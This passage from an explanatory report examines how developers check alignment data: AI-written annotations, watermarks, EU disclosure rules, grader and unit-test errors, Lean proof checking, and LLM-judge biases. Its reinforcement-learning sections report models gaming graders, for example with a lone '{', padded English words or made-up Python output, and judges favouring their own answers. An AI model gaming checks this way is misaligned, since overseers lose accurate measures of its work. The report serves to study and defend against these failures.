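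Newer detectors do much better on long, unedited passages, but the text from annotation work is often short and edited. The suspected AI answers to one of Xu and Malkin's questions had a median length of 31 words, and Xu and Malkin cite research in which even leading detectors were unreliable in realistic conditions. Two researchers who judged the answers by eye agreed fairly well with rules based on pasting and self-reports. The rules flagged 80% of the participants the researchers suspected, leaving 6 unflagged, and also flagged 11 whom the researchers did not suspect. Both methods may be wrong about the same people, so these figures measure agreement, not error rates.

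A preference label is usually a click, which has no style to detect, so the annotator's behaviour is the only evidence of who or what produced it. That evidence is weak. Xu and Malkin tried flagging people who left the survey page at least as often as there were open questions. The flag agreed with their other rules for 79.9% of participants, but it produced many false positives and false negatives. People also leave a page to check facts, which developers would want annotators to do.

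A watermark is a signal deliberately built into a model's text, so checkers don't have to guess the text's origin from its style. In one widely studied scheme, a secret key splits the vocabulary into two halves, with a new split after each token, and the model slightly favours one half. In human writing, about 50% of tokens fall in the favoured half. The chance that at least 130 of 200 tokens would fall there in unmarked text is below 1 in 50,000. In a 40-token answer, the same proportion (at least 26 tokens) would occur by chance about once in 25.

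Watermark detection works well for a developer that wants to recognise its own models' output in a purchased dataset. But the absence of a detected watermark is almost no evidence that a person wrote the text, because detection requires the key, many models add no watermark, people running an open model can switch watermarking off, and rewriting a text weakens the signal.

Much alignment data is deliberately written by AI, and logging which model produced each answer is far better than trying to work it out later. The model's identity matters partly because another model trained on its outputs can pick up some of its traits. Provenance does not settle whether to keep an example, however. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) concludes from an experiment with financial-risk data that knowing an example is synthetic does not establish whether removing it improves a later model.

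### What developers must disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) states that the summary must cover every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning. However, the template requires very little information about alignment data.

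Providers must link to public datasets only if they are "large", meaning more than 3% of all the public data of that type used in training. For a provider that used 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 300 billion tokens. The 9.01 million examples in the first stage of Rufus-Air would total 45 billion tokens even at 5,000 tokens each, so a general description would be enough. A company that becomes a provider by modifying someone else's model reports only the data used for the modification, and its alignment datasets could well exceed 3% of that smaller total.

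For private datasets that rightsholders have not licensed commercially, providers name only those already publicly known. They give a short narrative description of labels from people they commissioned, but need not give figures for pay, qualifications or agreement between annotators. The rules for synthetic data are more specific. A provider that trains on another model's outputs or feedback must name that model if it is a general-purpose model on the market, and otherwise describe it. Using a model to clean data doesn't count, so a provider would have to report an LLM judge that supplied preference labels but apparently not one that only filtered out bad examples.

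Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission set 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The summary could alert a buyer to an undisclosed teacher model, but it would not help with the nurse.

### What people still have to find out

The NSA guidance advises buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset is free from *known* compromised data, but a supplier who has never checked the data can honestly sign one. A more useful contract would list the checks the supplier must run, require the raw activity logs along with the labels, and give the buyer the right to visit and speak with annotators without a manager present.

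A visit can establish whether the nurses exist and whether one of them is using A-17's account. The visitor can also watch an annotator work through some new pairs and compare the speed with the logs. If the annotator took thirty seconds a pair in the logs but takes four minutes during the visit, the difference would need explaining, though some people slow down when watched.

Interviews work better with specific questions. Xu and Malkin asked participants whether they had used AI and promised that the answer would not affect their pay. Everyone on Prolific said no, including those whose pasting had made the researchers suspicious. Annotators would find it harder to bluff about why the grandmother should hear that antibiotics won't help, particularly away from a screen and within a few days of giving the label. They can also describe their quotas and pay rates, which a supplier may prefer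 to leave out.

A buyer should also consider the supplier's own interests. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) quotes Prolific's advertisement for "100% human, ID-checked participants". A company that makes that promise has reason to keep bots out, but also to play down any that get in. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study whose answer was "not yet" and notes that two of its authors work for Prolific. The study may still be right, but a buyer should want a second one from people with no commercial interest in the result. With annotation suppliers, the payment terms are often the problem. If the buyer pays only for accepted labels, the supplier loses money each time it catches a cheat. Paying for the checking as well, including the hours spent on labels the supplier then discards, removes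 some of the incentive to overlook cheating.

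## Correct or incorrect: labels that a test, an answer key or a proof can settle

Some labels don't depend on who or what wrote the answer. The product of 17 and 24 is 408 whether a nurse or a chatbot worked it out, and a program can check it. Such programs, called automatic graders, supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Developers can also run them over an existing dataset to find demonstrations and "chosen" answers that are wrong.

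A grader can accept a wrong answer (a false acceptance) or reject a right one (a false rejection). Papers on graders usually call these false positives and false negatives. The terms are reversed for a checker that flags bad examples, where a false positive is a good example that gets flagged.

### Final answers in mathematics

An answer checker first extracts the final answer from the response, usually from a box that the prompt requires. It then standardizes the notation and compares the result with the reference answer as text, as a number or as an algebraic expression. Without the extraction step, a program that searched the response for the reference answer 408 would wrongly accept "Not 408, as many people think, but 418".

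The later steps fail in less obvious ways. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning and gave them to four common checkers, so any rejection was an error. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, although Xin scored each checker only on the formats it is supposed to handle. For one checker with its default settings, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and a full stop after a correct answer could be enough for a rejection. Another checker allowed a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepted 10,001 when the right answer was 10,000. It accepted every off-by-one answer for references of 10,000 or more, but none for smaller references.

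Some tasks need a tolerance, and somebody has to choose it. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports an audit of 200 grader decisions on scientific computing tasks, which found two false acceptances and six false rejections. The paper attributes both false acceptances to circuit outputs that were one unit off but within the tolerance. In all six false rejections, the model had built the right surface from a different mesh.

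Xin's figures don't measure how often models write answers in these awkward forms. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based checkers on real responses. More than 99% of the answers that the checkers accepted were right, but the checkers rejected 14% of right answers on average. They did worse on harder datasets and on answers from stronger models, and one rejected 53% of the right answers to general science questions. *TinyV* (2025) attributes most of these wrong rejections to ordinary words in the response or the reference answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that *TinyV* found 38.5% of about 226,000 rejected responses to be right. That figure is a share of rejections, so it can be high even for a good checker if the model gets most questions right.

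One remedy is to have a language model recheck each rejected answer. When Huang and colleagues added this check to the rules, the model they trained averaged 57.3% on mathematics tests, against 55.0% with rules alone. They then fine-tuned the language-model checker, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers but worse in training. After about 450 training iterations, rewards rose sharply while true accuracy fell, because the model being trained had learned to give answers that the checker wrongly accepted, such as a lone "{" or a long run of gibberish. A checker that gave its verdict without first writing out its reasoning resisted these tricks.

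It is hard to predict how easily a given model can be fooled. Huang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, accepted non-answers of this kind about 1% of the time. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which the same model accepted single symbols and stock openings such as "Thought Process:" 66.8% of the time. The two studies used different tricks, and their prompts may also have affected the results. Developers would do better to test their own checker and prompt on a few hundred empty and formulaic answers than to rely on either figure.

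The answer key can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a set of ratings for individual steps in mathematical solutions.

### Word limits and other explicit constraints

A program can check "under 100 words" by splitting the text at spaces and counting the pieces. But a 98-word lease summary with four hyphens as bullet points has 102 pieces, so the program wrongly rejects it. A 103-word summary that includes "rent/deposit/notice" and "heating/water/internet" has only 99 pieces and passes. A dozen handwritten cases near the limit would expose both errors, but catching a summary of the wrong lease requires a separate check.

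Checking a constraint on language or tone requires a classifier, and a model can learn to exploit the classifier's errors. In one experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) withheld the reward from any answer that a language-detection library classified as English. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, but an OLMo model padded its answers with repeated English words until the library misclassified them as another language.

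### Unit tests

A unit test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose a task asks for a function that returns the median of a list, and the tests use [3, 1, 2] and [5]. A program that sorts the list and returns the middle item passes both tests, but it is wrong for most lists with an even number of items, where the median is the average of the middle two.

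Developers take larger tasks from the history of real software. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, has 500 tasks built from bug reports and feature requests that programmers have already resolved. The model sees the report or request and the old code, but not the tests. Its change must pass some tests that the old code failed and still pass others that the old code passed. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the report. A model that solves the problem but gives the function a different name fails, because the test file won't load.

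OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws. 35.5% had tests that required specific implementation details, and 18.8% had tests that required features missing from the task description. OpenAI chose these tasks because a model had trouble with them, so the rate for all 500 must be lower. Even if the other 362 tasks were perfect, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed.

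OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents and a researcher found 27.4% of the 731 public tasks broken, and a review by engineers found 34.1%. The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little. This was the fault engineers chose most often for 9.4% of all tasks, while in the agent review the share was 4.1%. Repairs so far have mostly addressed tests that check too much. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a corrected version of the benchmark that revises 102 tasks, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow.

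Weak tests, which let incorrect code pass, attract less attention because people rarely investigate a pass. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified and applied them to code changes from 30 leading entries. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 changes that had passed before, or about 20%, according to the counts in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026). Of 100 rejected changes that the SWE-ABS team read, 47 had faulty logic and 35 were incomplete. The team also repaired its own tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because they required incidental details of the reference solution.

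*SWE-Proof* (2026) reports a higher figure. An AI auditor looked for new tests that a model's change would fail and the reference solution would pass, and found one for 26.8% of the changes that had passed every original test. A test that imports `get_annotation` would meet that standard, even though it would count against a correct solution. The 26.8% therefore probably includes some changes that were correct but different from the reference solution, so it seems safer to treat it as an upper estimate.

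Tests for training tasks can also accept wrong code. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which an automated attacker got code known to be wrong past the tests in 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks, and in at least 25% of the tasks in R2E-Gym, a collection of training environments. When language models wrote new tests to close the gaps, 61.9% of those tests wrongly rejected the reference solution. This particular fault is easy to catch by running the reference solution against every new test.

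Whole web applications are harder to test. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) point out in *WebCraftBench* that a grader reading the source code may give credit for a feature that users can't reach because a button is broken. An agent that clicks through the application may mark a working feature as failed because the agent never found it.

### "Wrong" actions that were right

In some preference datasets the answer key covers only one side of each pair. To train a reward model for web agents, developers take an action from a successful demonstration, such as clicking "Search", and pair it with another action on the same page, which they label as worse. The demonstration shows only that the first action can lead to success. The other action might also work, since many websites offer several routes to the same place.

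Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences*, checked 100 random pairs by hand from each of two such datasets. They found that 30 of the 100 "wrong" actions in WebArbiter, an earlier dataset, were valid alternatives, compared with 12 in their own SurfPRM-Data, which was built from the same demonstrations. For SurfPRM-Data, they had limited the wrong actions to elements that were on the page, and some of their rules excluded elements close to the right one on known routes through the site. A strong language model then judged each pair five times. They dropped a pair only if the model contradicted the label all five times, which removed 179 of 10,000 pairs.

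The resulting pass rate of 98.21% is the share of pairs the filter kept, not the share with correct labels. If 12% of the remaining 9,821 pairs are wrong, nearly 1,200 bad pairs got through, and the filter caught at most 13% of the total. A sample of 100 is small, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 20%, but even at 7% the filter would have missed about four bad pairs in five. The researchers could have dropped every pair on which the model disagreed with the label three times out of five, though they would have lost more good pairs. Trying out the alternative action would be an even stronger check, but a live website can't easily be reset after an agent has submitted a form.

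### Why false acceptances do more damage in reinforcement learning

In a fixed dataset, a false acceptance leaves in one bad example and a false rejection throws out one good one. In reinforcement learning the model keeps producing new answers, and training pushes it towards whatever the grader accepts. GRPO, a common method, samples several answers to each question and gives answer *i* an advantage of

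A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r_i is 1 if the grader accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely, whether the grader was right about them or not.

Random grading errors mostly slow training down. If a grader accepts a share *a* of wrong answers and rejects a share *b* of right ones, regardless of what the answers look like, the average gap in reward between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 1 − a − b. Right answers still earn more on average as long as that number is positive. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a model trained with reversed rewards on 40% of the questions still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. Reversed rewards hurt some other models much more.

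The result can be very different if the wrongly accepted answers have something in common. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 hard problems and solves 200. The grader accepts those 200 and also 16 of the 800 wrong answers, or 2%, because it accepts any answer containing the sentence "I have verified this result", and all 16 contain it. A genuine attempt gets a reward about 20% of the time, while an answer with that sentence gets one every time. For simplicity, this example assumes that each approach's share of the next round's answers equals its share of this round's rewards, and that the model gets no better at solving problems.

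| Round | Answers accepted | Answers correct | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 22% | 20% | 2% |
| 1 | 26% | 19% | 9% |
| 2 | 43% | 15% | 33% |
| 3 | 73% | 7% | 71% |
| 4 | 92% | 2% | 92% |

The last column is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts. Anyone watching only the reward would see rapid progress. If the grader had instead accepted a random 2% of wrong answers, the rate would have stayed at 2%, because no way of writing a wrong answer would have been rewarded more often than another. If it had rejected right answers that ended in a full stop, the model could have learned to leave out the full stop and lost little.

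Egashira and colleagues produced such a collapse in a real training run. They trained models on sums with decimals, using a grader that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report that when the word was "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. The model had learned to write Python code and make up its output. When the word was "Certainly", the model mostly still did the sums after opening with that word, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

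Not every learnable error spreads. In the same experiments, phrases that were rare at the start and tended to accompany wrong answers usually disappeared. The trick spreads easily in the invented example because the model solves only a fifth of the problems and never improves, and Gupta and Joshi note that models exploit graders most readily when they rarely earn rewards honestly. They also describe a study in which weak unit tests raised the training reward by about 8 points but left performance on other tasks almost unchanged, and the share of false acceptances did not grow over 800 training steps.

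The grader's error rate before training is therefore a poor guide to how much harm its errors will do. Egashira and colleagues also tested a grader that accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one. When they limited the accepted errors to one side of the right answer, which halved the range, the grader made fewer mistakes at the start but the trained models did worse.

It makes sense to look for these errors among the accepted answers and to keep looking as training goes on. In the example, a person who reads 50 of the 216 answers accepted at the start has about a 98% chance of seeing the suspicious sentence in a wrong answer, compared with about 55% for a person who reads 50 of all 1,000 answers.

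### What a proof checker confirms

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Its small core program, the kernel, checks that each step of a proof follows from the rules. This makes Lean far more reliable than the other graders, but errors can still occur outside the kernel. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that let a search tool report success on a theorem the kernel had never checked. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug.

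More often the error is in the statement rather than the kernel. Suppose someone wants to express that subtracting 1 from a number and adding it back changes nothing, and writes that (n − 1) + 1 = n for every natural number n. Lean's natural numbers don't include negatives, so Lean computes 0 − 1 as 0. When n = 0, the left side is therefore 1 and the statement is false. A model could find a correct argument for the intended fact and still never earn a reward. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove as written. Two AI provers had proved none of the originals. After the corrections, one proved three and the other proved two.

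The opposite error happened with Problem 124 from a collection of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal version was weaker than what Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until an AI system called Aristotle found a trivial proof of it.

Software can find some faulty statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems and got 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with a proof that something was wrong. Neither number gives an error rate, because many of the problems are copies of one another. Half of the 398 came from one dataset that stored its problems as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, so a model could "prove" a problem by citing it.

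Language models can compare a statement with its source, but they raise many false alarms. In a test on 92 problems, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the known mismatches, but only 24% of its flags were correct. Such flags are good enough for deciding what people should read first. *M2F* (2026), which describes a system for translating textbooks into Lean, uses model reviewers only for this purpose and leaves the decision to a human audit, because the models that write and review a statement may miss the same errors.

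People can miss discrepancies too. *Fyan* (2026) describes a case in which experts and an LLM judge approved a formal statement because they both assumed that a space was finite-dimensional. That assumption holds throughout the source textbook but wasn't stated in the passage, and a stricter comparison of the two texts caught the difference.

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person must still confirm that the statement matches the intended claim. Likewise, a person must check that a test suite captures the task it stands for. SWE-Proof replaces the tests with a formal specification, which lets a proof cover every possible input instead of the few in the tests, but a person then has to check the specification.

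That person can use three questions from *ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad problems. Its reviewers ask whether the checker tests every essential condition, rejects plausible but invalid answers, and accepts valid answers other than the stored one. For the median function, a reviewer asking the second question should try a list of four numbers.

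## How far LLM judges can be trusted where there is no answer key

Most alignment data have no correct answer, like 408, to check against. No program can test whether an apology sounds sincere, or whether a summary has left out the part the reader needed. Developers who cannot pay people to compare millions of answers therefore use LLM judges to label new pairs and to look for doubtful labels in existing data.

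### Setting up a judge

To judge the pair about the grandmother's cold, a program sends the model the user's question, the two answers marked A and B, a rubric, and an instruction to reply "A", "B" or "tie". The wording of the rubric can determine the result in advance. A rubric based on medical accuracy favours the answer about viruses, while one based on respect for the grandmother's wishes favours the answer that lets the doctor decide.

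The program should then send the same prompt with the answers swapped, because many models tend to pick the answer in one position. If the model picks the same answer both times, the program records that answer as the better one. If it picks the same position both times, such as "A", the verdict depended on the position, and the program can record a tie, drop the pair or pass it to a person.

The alternative is to have the judge score each answer separately and to compare the scores afterwards. This removes the order problem and needs fewer calls when there are many answers. Scoring ten answers to one prompt takes ten calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 90. But the scores are imprecise. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the same 2,000 answers from 0 to 10. The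 two models gave the same score only 16.7% of the time and differed by 0.54 points on average. A half-point gap between two answers, like many of those in UltraFeedback, is therefore about as large as the average gap between these two judges' scores for the same answer.

LLM judges also score some qualities less consistently than others. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) asked three open models to rate summaries from 1 to 5 and repeated each request three times. Two of the models gave fairly consistent ratings for coherence and faithfulness to the source, but much less consistent ratings for fluency.

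### Preferences and correct answers

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report the broadest recent test of judges in *Reliability without Validity*. In March and April 2026, they collected about 541,000 judgments on three sets of pairs from 21 judges across nine providers. The judges dated from spring 2024 to March 2026. All of them received the same pairwise prompt, with output randomness turned off. Their reasoning was also suppressed as far as possible, so the results may understate what the reasoning models can do.

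MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers, which human experts labelled as a win for one side or a tie. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding, labelled for objective correctness. The judges do not see those labels, so JudgeBench tests how well they would do on factual data without an answer key. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

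Five of the judges show the range of results. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the order of the two answers is swapped.

| Judge | MT-Bench agreement | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench agreement | JudgeBench kappa | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 | 96.4% | 0.841 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 95.6% | 0.875 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
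| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.457 | 81.2% | 0.606 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 66.4% | 0.283 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.406 | 64.5% | 0.289 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

On MT-Bench, Llama 3.3 70B looks almost as good as Gemini 3.1 Pro. On JudgeBench, it is right about two thirds of the time, when guessing would be right half the time, and it drops from fifth to twentieth among the 21 judges. MiniMax M2.7 rises from seventeenth to fifth. Anyone who chose a judge by its MT-Bench score to check answers to mathematics questions could easily choose one of the worst.

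The difference greatly affects how well a judge can find bad labels. Suppose 500 of 10,000 factual pairs have their labels swapped, and a judge flags every pair whose label it disagrees with. A judge that is right on 96% of pairs, whether or not their labels are swapped, flags 480 swapped pairs and 380 good ones, so 56% of its flags are correct. A judge that is right on 66% flags 330 swapped pairs and 3,230 good ones, so only 9% of its flags are correct.

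Between GPT-4o (May 2024) and GPT-5.4 (March 2026), kappa rose from 0.309 to 0.606 on JudgeBench but only from 0.451 to 0.457 on MT-Bench. The likely reason is that people disagree about which MT-Bench answers are better. Yang and colleagues cite 81–82% agreement between two people on that benchmark. If each person matches some underlying best verdict equally often, and independently of the other, two people who agree on 81% of pairs would each match it on about 89%. A judge that always gave the best verdict would then agree with either person on only about 89% of pairs. All 21 judges agreed with the human labels on 79% to 85%, so they had little room to improve.

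### What the gap between agreement and kappa contains

Norman and colleagues draw a harsher conclusion from MT-Bench, arguing that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges can tell answers apart because every judge's kappa was at least 0.338 lower than its raw agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had a raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511.

The correction for chance cannot account for a gap that large. When there are two labels and each is equally common, chance agreement is 0.5, and raw agreement of 0.849 gives

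kappa = (0.849 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.70

The remaining difference comes from ties. The raw figure leaves out every pair that the human expert called a tie, while kappa includes those pairs. With three labels the paper puts chance agreement at about one third, so a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to

agreement on all pairs = 0.511 × (1 − 1/3) + 1/3 = 0.67

About 17.5 of the 33.8 points come from including the ties again, and about 16.3 come from correcting for chance. If the judge rarely answers "tie", chance agreement is somewhat above one third, and the ties account for closer to two fifths of the gap than half.

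Chance agreement is higher when labels are lopsided, as with the two raters who called nearly every pair fit for training, than when they are balanced, where it falls to about a third with three labels. The paper attributes the larger gap on MT-Bench to its balanced labels, but wrongly says that they raise chance agreement.

JudgeBench has a similar but smaller mismatch between agreement and kappa. On evenly split two-way labels, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 96.4% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.93, but the reported kappa is 0.841, which corresponds to about 92% agreement. The raw figure probably leaves out some verdicts here too. Even at 92%, Gemini 3.1 Pro would be far ahead of Llama 3.3 70B.

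Ties matter to someone checking training data because they are the pairs on which an expert saw no clear difference. A developer who needs a winner for every pair will still get one from the judge for these pairs, but the 85% figure excludes ties, so it does not measure how good those labels are.

### Order, repetition and length

Norman and colleagues score position bias by showing each pair in both orders and measuring how far answer A's share of wins is from one half. The scores range from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. A score of 0.192 would mean that A won either 69% or 31% of the time. Without ties, either share would require the judge to change its verdict on at least 38% of pairs when the answers were swapped, but Qwen 3 8B did so on only 18.9%. Verdicts of "tie" may have inflated the score, because they lower A's share of wins even when the judge has no preference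 for a position.

The flip rate is easier to interpret than the bias score, and it catches a problem that the bias score can miss because flips towards A and flips towards B cancel out. MiniMax M2.7 had a bias of only 0.020 but changed its verdict on 18.1% of MT-Bench pairs, nearly as often as Qwen 3 8B. Some of these flips were probably random rather than caused by the order, since MiniMax M2.7 was also the least repeatable judge on that benchmark. But a label that depends on chance is no better than one that depends on position. Norman and colleagues recommend checking that the bias of a highly repeatable judge is below 0.10, but a limit on the flip rate would be more useful.

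Flips are more common on difficult pairs. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 12.7% of MT-Bench pairs and 38.0% of the harder JudgeBench pairs. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 flipped slightly less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, perhaps because a judge that can solve the problem is less affected by the layout.

Dropping the pairs on which a judge flips its verdict removes some errors but leaves many. Llama 3.3 70B flipped on 25.3% of JudgeBench pairs and was right on 66.4% overall. If it was right on half of the pairs where it flipped, it was right on about 72% of the rest, which means more than a quarter of its stable verdicts were wrong.

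Repeating the same prompt is a weaker test than swapping the answers, because a judge that always picked the first answer would give the same verdict on every run. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the two highest position-bias scores, yet their verdicts hardly changed between runs, with reliabilities of 0.992 and 0.988 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This combination is to be expected when an error is systematic, though Norman and colleagues call it a paradox.

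High repeatability also depends on turning the randomness off. Haldar and Hockenmaier left it on. Their most consistent model, Qwen3-32B, gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of items. They also asked the models whether summaries were consistent with their source articles, and compared the verdicts with human labels:

| Model | One run, with randomness | Majority of three runs | Randomness off |
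|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Each percentage is the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones. Turning off the randomness made the verdicts repeatable but very slightly less accurate. Taking a majority vote helped a little, and it also shows which items split the vote and so are good candidates for a second look.

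A script that always puts the chosen answer first can hide order effects completely. The standard loading code for RewardBench does this, so a judge that always replied "A" would agree with every label. Many preference datasets store the chosen answer before the rejected one, and a script that copies the two fields into a prompt in that order will make the same mistake. Kappa can reveal this mistake, because it is exactly 0 for good and bad judges alike when the data contain only one label. Norman and colleagues shuffled the answers before using the benchmark, and kappa then ranged from 0.616 to 0.898.

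Bias toward longer answers seems to be a smaller problem than it used to be. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers for all 21 judges on MT-Bench. They contrast this with research from around 2023, in which length and style had a large influence, and warn that they tried only one rubric. Their measure also doesn't control for quality. If the longer answers in a set are usually better, a fair judge's verdicts should correlate with length, and a correlation of zero could mean that the judge marks long answers down. A more direct test would be to pad a decent answer with repetition and see whether it starts to win.

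### Judges that prefer their own answers

Developers often use the same model to write answers and to judge them. If the model picks its own answers most of the time, it may be biased, or its answers may be the best.

Yang and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by looking only at answers of about the same quality. They collected 20 models' answers to 100 questions and had GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro score each answer for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. They counted two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. In one such pair, both answers recommended cleaning a showerhead with a bag of vinegar and differed only in presentation and a few optional tips.

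The researchers then measured how often each model chose its own answer from a pair of equal quality. They subtracted a baseline taken from comparisons that did not involve the model's own answers, which was meant to remove the effects of answer order and general style preferences. They also excluded any model that failed to pick the better answer in at least 80 of 100 pairs with a large difference in quality, because a judge that guesses at random would appear unbiased.

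Stronger models often favoured their own answers as much as weaker ones did, or more. Several leading models did so even though they could tell good answers from bad ones. When the researchers had the judges compare the answers on each quality separately, the bias fell by 31.5% on average.

These results depend on two other language models to decide which answers are equal. Those models' scores differed by 0.54 points on average, so some of the "equal" pairs must contain one better answer, and choosing it would not indicate bias. Averaging the two scores reduces this problem. Three experts also grouped 1,000 answers by quality, using answers the researchers had chosen because they were hard to separate. The experts' groups matched the automatic classification for 79.8% of pairs. This agreement supports the general finding more than it supports a precise bias score for any one model.

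Self-preference is a particular problem in training data because it consistently favours one style, and a model trained on thousands of such pairs can learn that style. Using a judge from another company helps, though Yang and colleagues also cite research in which judges favoured related models. A developer can avoid using related judges only with a record of which model wrote each answer.

### Agreement with specialists

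Ordinary raters may agree with a judge because both miss problems that a specialist would notice. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs in Expert Knowledge Tasks* (2024), Szymanski and colleagues found that an LLM judge and specialists agreed on the better answer 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health. Judges have since improved so much, at least on questions with correct answers, that these figures are mainly of historical interest. Some of the disagreement in dietetics was presumably about facts that current models know.

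A newer study covers a field where facts settle far fewer questions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. One question was what research would help when defences against malicious instructions do well in tests but fail against new attacks in use. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal had four scorers, who rated it first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

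Before the discussions, the preferences implied by one researcher's scores agreed with those of other researchers only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After the discussions, agreement was 68% for scores that the researcher was strongly confident about. The final benchmark keeps only such scores, and only pairs whose scores differ by at least two points, which leaves 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would match the labels on these pairs 77% of the time.

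The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. Every other model scored within the range that guessing could produce, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents.

With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of about 10 points either way, so the benchmark cannot rank the models. The human figure is also uncertain, because often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. Baig and colleagues instead drew a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the person who set the label. For the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Even so, the human estimates are well above the best model's 60%.

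The order of the proposals explains some of the failure. Swapping them changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, and models more sensitive to order tended to do worse, even though the score averaged over both orders. Self-preference cannot explain the failure, because the same model wrote both proposals in every pair.

Another cause was that the models misapplied the rubric. It told raters not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did this when both proposals came from the same question. Fable 5 matched the labels on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have matched only about 4 of the 18 pairs that shared a question. With so few matches, it was probably applying a rule consistently, but not the one in the rubric. When the researchers left the question out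 of the prompt, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

Other changes to the set-up had mixed effects. Fable 5 rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, but it was the only model that improved with more reasoning both when comparing proposals and when scoring them one at a time. Showing the models examples of researchers' preferences helped only some of them. Models given examples often relied on shortcuts in their explanations, such as which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like.

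A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that both the researchers and Fable 5 had too little to work with. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. The schedule supports the ten-minute estimate, since researchers had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes of discussion for every 15 proposals. With a day for each proposal, both people and models might agree more often.

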